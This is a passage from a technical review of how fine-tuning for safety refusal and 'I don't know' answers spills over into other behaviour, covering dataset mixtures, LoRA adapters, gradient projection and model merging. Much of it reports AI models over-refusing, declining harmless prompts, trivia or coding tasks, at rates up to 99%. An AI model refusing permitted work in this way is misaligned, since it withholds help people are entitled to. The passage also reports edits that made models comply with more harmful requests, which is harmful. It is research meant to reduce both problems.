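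This is encouraging evidence that refusals don't spill over to factual questions when the training mixture is broad, and it agrees with Meta's result for Llama 2. But each PopQA prompt included 15 worked examples, which probably encouraged the model to answer. The score also counts only correct answers, so it can't show whether the model declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

Including CoCoNot also does not ensure that a model learns to abstain. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, Tülu 3 abstained less on questions with missing context after the training stage that included this data. CoCoNot made up 1.2% of the examples in that stage, and only some of its requests were incomplete. Most of the other examples taught the model to answer.

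Later training stages can also weaken what a model learned from the data. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 after reinforcement learning. The score fell during preference training even though that stage used prompts from all three safety datasets.

OLMo 2 used a variant of Tülu 3's mixture for supervised fine-tuning, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). In Olmo 3's ordinary chat model, CoCoNot makes up a smaller share of the supervised fine-tuning data, about 0.5% according to the figures in *Alignment Pretraining*. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a separate fine-tuning dataset for the model that reasons before replying.

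### Choosing the examples

A developer should settle the categories first, because the right reply depends on the product. CoCoNot's labels for unsupported requests suit a plain chatbot, but an assistant that can open links and read files should comply with many of those requests. Training it on the original labels would teach it to deny abilities it has. The developer should remove or relabel the requests the assistant can fulfill, update the date-related examples, and add questions that the model gets wrong.

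The right ratio of contrast examples to refusals depends on the dataset. In CoCoNot, one contrast example for every ten refusals helped considerably, but the model still declined 18% of the answerable prompts. For a narrow dataset, equal numbers are a sensible starting point, because a small number of date-related refusals was enough to affect trivia. Each category also needs its own contrast examples. Son and colleagues' safety data was nearly all contrast examples, yet the models trained on it still declined more trivia questions. Adding answerable trivia questions would address that problem more directly. For mixed requests, the contrast examples should include some requests that the model can answer in full.

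The next step is to word the replies. For safety refusals, the evidence favours varying the opening and giving a reason that names the request. A developer who wants a clear refusal can put it later in the reply, which causes less over-refusal than opening with it. For knowledge abstention, a short, honest "I don't know" may be safer than an explanation the model can't support, provided the training set also includes enough similar questions with answers.

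The last step is to check the data and then the trained model, because datasets don't always teach what their labels suggest. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found examples in Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data, that teach the model to comply with unsafe requests. The model's results on XSTest and on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, also got worse during preference training. To look for such conflicts, a developer can list the harmful prompts with compliant replies and the answerable questions with refusals across the whole mixture, not only the safety files.

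Training prompts can also overlap with the tests. Tülu 3's developers searched for runs of eight tokens shared with the safety tests and, as a result, removed 0.7% of WildJailbreak, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 5.4% of their real user conversations. The overlap was largest in these conversations, which are general chat data, so a developer checking only the safety datasets would have missed it.

The trained model should be evaluated separately on each category, because an average can hide a fall in abstention on incomplete requests if safety refusal rises. The developer should also repeat the training with different random seeds before choosing between similar mixtures. When Tülu 3's developers changed only the seed, the 70-billion-parameter model's average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. That 2.6-point range is wider than the 2.1-point difference between the smaller model's averages with and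 without all its safety data.

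## Limiting the change to the model: low-rank adapters and protected directions

A developer can also limit spillover by restricting how training changes the model's weights. They can confine each update to a few directions, or block updates along directions that matter for behaviour worth keeping. Both methods work with any training set.

### How a low-rank adapter works

A language model keeps most of its weights in large matrices. Each matrix W turns a list of numbers x, such as an activation, into another list, Wx. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes W, trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

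W′ = W + (α ÷ r)BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses the rank r and the scale α. When α equals r, the formula becomes W + BA.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 numbers each, for a total of 131,072, less than 0.8% as many. After training, the developer can permanently add the product BA to W, and the model then runs as fast as before.

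At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapter changes the output by α(a·x)b. The number a·x measures how strongly the input contains one pattern, and the adapter adds b in proportion to that number.

### Why a small update may or may not reduce spillover

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, argue for adapters in a way that could also apply to spillover. When they fully fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, the weight changes in most layers had a stable rank (roughly the number of directions that carry much of a change) of about 40 to 100. Earlier research suggested that one or a few directions largely control safety refusal. If so, the rest of the change is unnecessary and may disturb other abilities.

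They analyse this in a simplified setting, a linear regression that has learned one task and then learns another. If the new task needs rank r₀ and the adapter has a higher rank r, the error on the old task is at most about

C × (r − r₀) ÷ D,

where C is the error from always predicting zero, and D measures how many directions the old task is spread over. With 15 ranks more than necessary, the limit is 13% of C when D is 118.5, but 97% when D is 15.5. Full fine-tuning in this setting always ends with an error of at least C on the old task.

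The analysis assumes that the two tasks depend on orthogonal parts of the input. This may not hold for safety refusal and knowledge abstention, whose internal directions overlapped heavily in the models Son and colleagues studied. A rank-1 adapter trained on refusals could strengthen the part they share and so make the model decline more trivia questions too.

A low rank also doesn't limit the size of a change or the number of prompts it affects. If the pattern a is present in most questions, the adapter will push the model towards b on most questions. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analysed a toy model in which forgetting depended on the size of the adapter's change and the depth of the network.

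### Adapters and full fine-tuning on refusal data

Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared full fine-tuning with rank-1 adapters on three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The training data paired harmful requests with refusals and had no contrast examples. The adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that violate common policies. Full fine-tuning lowered scores on maths, science and coding tests, while the adapters mostly kept them close to the original level.

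Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure over-refusal, but an appendix suggests that it was a problem. The standard coding tests begin each answer with a line introducing a Python script. The researchers removed this line because it made the fully fine-tuned model write code when it would otherwise often have refused. Some of that model's apparent loss of coding ability was therefore probably over-refusal, which the adapters seem to have largely avoided, but only a separate count of refusals could confirm this.

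The adapters lost their advantage on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning, with a smaller D, and is therefore easier to disturb. But this model was also far smaller than the others, so its size could be the reason.

Adapters don't prevent over-refusal when the training data is one-sided. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, trained rank-32 adapters only on refusals, and the resulting models refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless prompts. Their own method limits which weights can change instead of limiting the rank. They look for the parts of the model that most affect whether it refuses, train only those parts (under 5% of the parameters), and add the resulting change to the original model at an adjustable strength.

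The table compares results from both studies. The figures from Kasliwal and colleagues are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts about crime.

| Version | Intended refusals | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman, full fine-tuning | Large improvement | Not measured, but often refused coding tasks | Clearly lower |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman, rank-1 adapter | Similar improvement | Not measured | Close to the original |
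| Kasliwal and colleagues, original model | 42.2% | 1.2% | MMLU 63.1, GSM8K 84.4 |
| Kasliwal and colleagues, selected weights | 83.6% | 2.6% | MMLU 64.1, GSM8K 83.2 |

When Kasliwal and colleagues trained the same type of layer without selecting weights, the model refused 86.0% of the harmful prompts but also 15.4% of the harmless ones. Choosing the right weights therefore seems to matter more than making the update small. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they capped refusals of harmless prompts when choosing its strength but tuned the alternatives only on harmful prompts.

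Neither study trained models to say "I don't know", and there is little evidence on using adapters for that purpose. A rank of 1 may not be enough, because learning which facts it doesn't know could take a model more directions than refusing harmful requests, which may need only a few.

### How much adapters forget

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) measured how well models keep earlier abilities during ordinary fine-tuning. After training on coding instructions, models scored 0.509 on tests of earlier abilities with a rank-64 adapter and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. On maths instructions, models trained with a rank-256 adapter forgot nearly as much as fully fine-tuned models, scoring 0.567 compared with 0.559.

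Adapters also reduce the loss of safety refusal but don't prevent it. When Cao and colleagues trained chat models on ordinary data, full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than adapters did, and the fully fine-tuned models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. But all 21 adapters trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, also weakened refusal, raising compliance by a median of 22 percentage points.

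A model trained with an adapter sometimes forgets less because it has learned less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, on several tasks in a row. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with adapters, but full fine-tuning gave higher final average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that models trained with adapters forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, except at high learning rates, where they forgot more.

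The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, explains many of the conflicting results. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters. LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings, and a high learning rate accounted for one of the exceptions. According to *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), full fine-tuning can learn better and forget less than LoRA if its learning rate is low enough. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, so a lower rate might have preserved more of the fully fine-tuned models' reasoning.

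### When edits for truthfulness weaken refusal

A small change to a model can have a large effect on its safety. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested two existing methods for making models more truthful and a rank-1 adapter of their own. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all three improved truthfulness but also made the model comply with more harmful requests.

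The next table gives the adapter's results, in percent, at four of the strengths they tested. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Strength of the edit | Correct on TruthfulQA | Unsafe replies on AdvBench | Unsafe replies on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Mild | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Moderate | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| Strong | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

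Mahmoud and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. Some heads contributed to false answers and also to refusals, so weakening them reduced both.

Strong edits might also simply damage the model. Some of the sample replies open with garbled words, and Mahmoud and colleagues report no tests of the edited model's general ability. But damage alone is unlikely to explain everything, because accuracy on TruthfulQA kept rising from the mild edit to the strong one, and the sample replies soon become fluent. Lim and colleagues found a similar loss of refusal after suppressing abstention, even though they did not count invalid output as an answer. Partial damage is still possible, since refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply, and an edit could disrupt those words while leaving later text intact. Testing random edits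 of the same size and measuring general ability at every strength would help separate these explanations.

These edits also differ from "I don't know" training because they push the model towards correct answers rather than abstaining. In Son and colleagues' experiment, "I don't know" training raised refusals of AdvBench prompts instead of lowering them. The two results are compatible if a model has a general tendency to decline that these edits weaken and "I don't know" training strengthens.

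### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a remedy that removes part of each training update. If g is the gradient of a training example and u is a direction of length 1 that the developer wants to protect, the remaining update is

g⊥ = g − (u·g)u.

For example, if g is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then u·g is 3 and the remaining update is (0, 4). Training can still move the weights in the second direction but not in the first. To protect several directions, the developer finds a set of perpendicular directions of length 1 that covers them all, puts these in the columns of a matrix Q, and computes

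g⊥ = g − QQᵀg.

The researchers found the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They kept the features linked to refusal, except any that were also linked to false answers.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless common-sense questions. The table gives the results in percent. The general score is an average over seven tests, mostly of reasoning.

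| Training | General score | TruthfulQA | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 34.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68.7 | 34.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| LoRA | 76.4 | 33.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| With refusal features protected | 75.1 | 36.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The TruthfulQA scores here come from a multiple-choice version, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table. Mahmoud and colleagues report a gain of about 19 points in the general score over plain fine-tuning, but they give the plain fine-tuning average as 56.15, when the seven scores behind it average 68.7. With the corrected average, the gain is about 6 points, and the protected model scores slightly lower than ordinary LoRA.

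The safety benefit is better supported, and it clearly depends on which features are protected. When the researchers protected randomly chosen features instead of refusal features, the model gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of AdvBench prompts, about the same as with ordinary LoRA. When they repeated the training with harmful examples added to the data, unsafe replies reached 55.2% with LoRA and 40.0% with random features protected, but only 4.0% with refusal features protected.

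Mahmoud and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, and neither AdvBench nor StrongREJECT can detect it. Multiple-choice tests often compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they can miss that a model has become more reluctant to answer.

The projection blocks movement in both directions along the protected directions, so in principle it could stop "I don't know" training from either weakening safety refusal or increasing over-refusal. But if abstention relies on the same directions, the projection would also make abstention harder to learn.

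The order of operations can matter when reproducing this method. The researchers used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each part of the gradient separately. If the projection comes before this rescaling, the final update may again contain some of the protected direction. Projecting the final update avoids this.

### Combining separately trained changes

A developer could train one adapter on harmful requests and another on unanswerable questions, then add both:

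W′ = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂,

where s₁ and s₂ set the strength of each. This makes it easy to weaken or remove one adapter without retraining the other. But neither adapter has learned to work alongside the other. If both push the model towards declining, a safe request that neither would cause it to refuse alone could cross the line when they are combined.

The closest evidence comes from *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, which merged whole models, not adapters. Higher scores are better on all three tests in the table, including OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal.

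| Model and training | Salad-Bench (safety) | OR-Bench | HaluEval-Wild (honesty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** original | 91.2 | 27.0 | 53.5 |
| Honesty only | 92.2 | 22.0 | 54.7 |
| Harmlessness only | 92.4 | 27.9 | 53.3 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 |
| Best merged model | 89.9 | 69.3 | 58.2 |
| **Mistral-7B** original | 78.1 | 74.7 | 62.2 |
| Honesty only | 84.0 | 60.8 | 65.2 |
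| Harmlessness only | 85.4 | 69.5 | 59.0 |
| Best data mixture | 81.9 | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| Best merged model | 84.3 | 80.3 | 61.5 |

Honesty training alone worsened over-refusal in both models, by 5 points in Llama and 14 in Mistral. This is another sign of spillover, although the honesty data was designed to teach truthful answers in general, not just abstention.

Merging did better than mixing on OR-Bench, but the merged models also included training for helpfulness. Training Llama on data for helpfulness and harmlessness, without merging, raised its OR-Bench score to 58.9. So the results don't show that merging an honesty model with a harmlessness model would be enough. The best merged Llama scored slightly lower on safety than the original.

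Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, introduced AlignX, which trains experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty separately and keeps them apart. A router sets the weight of each expert for each request. The experts are full components of the network, not low-rank adapters.

When the complete system was built on Llama-2-7B, 29.4% of its replies to a set of harmful prompts were still unsafe. Its honesty score, which multiplies the share of truthful replies by the share of informative ones, was 91.1%, compared with 98.7% for TrinityX, an earlier system of the same kind. A model that was truthful 90% of the time and informative 60% of the time would score 54%. A correct "I don't know" is truthful but gives little information, so the score can penalise the behaviour that abstention training is meant to produce. Kashyap and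 colleagues did not test abstention or over-refusal.

### Choosing the settings and repeating the tests

For safety refusals, a low rank is a sensible starting point. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance between safety and reasoning in their 14-billion-parameter model. A developer can raise the rank if the model doesn't learn the intended behaviour. But a low rank doesn't guarantee small side effects. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a rank-8 adapter reduced a model's coding scores more than full fine-tuning did.

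LoRA and full fine-tuning each need a separate search for the best learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. With a suitable rate for each method, LoRA scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, results described as equivalent in the paper. Developers who still see too much forgetting can penalise harmful changes during adapter training, which improved the balance between learning and forgetting in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025).

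The choice of layers also matters. In the 48-layer model that Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested, adapters worked better in 16 middle layers than in 16 early or late ones. Adapting one matrix within each layer was enough. This matrix, the "up-projection", expands the activation for further processing. These results come from one model trained on refusals, so the best layers for abstention may differ.

Developers should compare settings at similar rates of intended refusal. Vasisht and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B to avoid chosen harmless topics. After supervised fine-tuning, it declined 90% of questions on those topics and 41% of questions on related topics that it should have answered. Further preference training at a tenth of the learning rate cut the unwanted refusals to 10%, but it also cut the intended ones to 49%. Comparing only the unwanted refusals would make the second version seem much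 better than it is.

Permanently adding a single adapter to the weights, rather than keeping it separate, should change the model's behaviour only slightly, through rounding. Adding a second adapter or changing the strength of either one can change the behaviour a great deal, so the developer should then repeat every test.

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* has a useful safety test for adapters, with 420 harmful prompts from three sources and 350 harmless ones, many of which sound alarming. A developer would add answerable and unanswerable questions to test when the model says "I don't know," and would also test general ability. Results also depend on the random seed. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, changing the seed alone shifted compliance with harmful prompts by as much as 26 percentage points.
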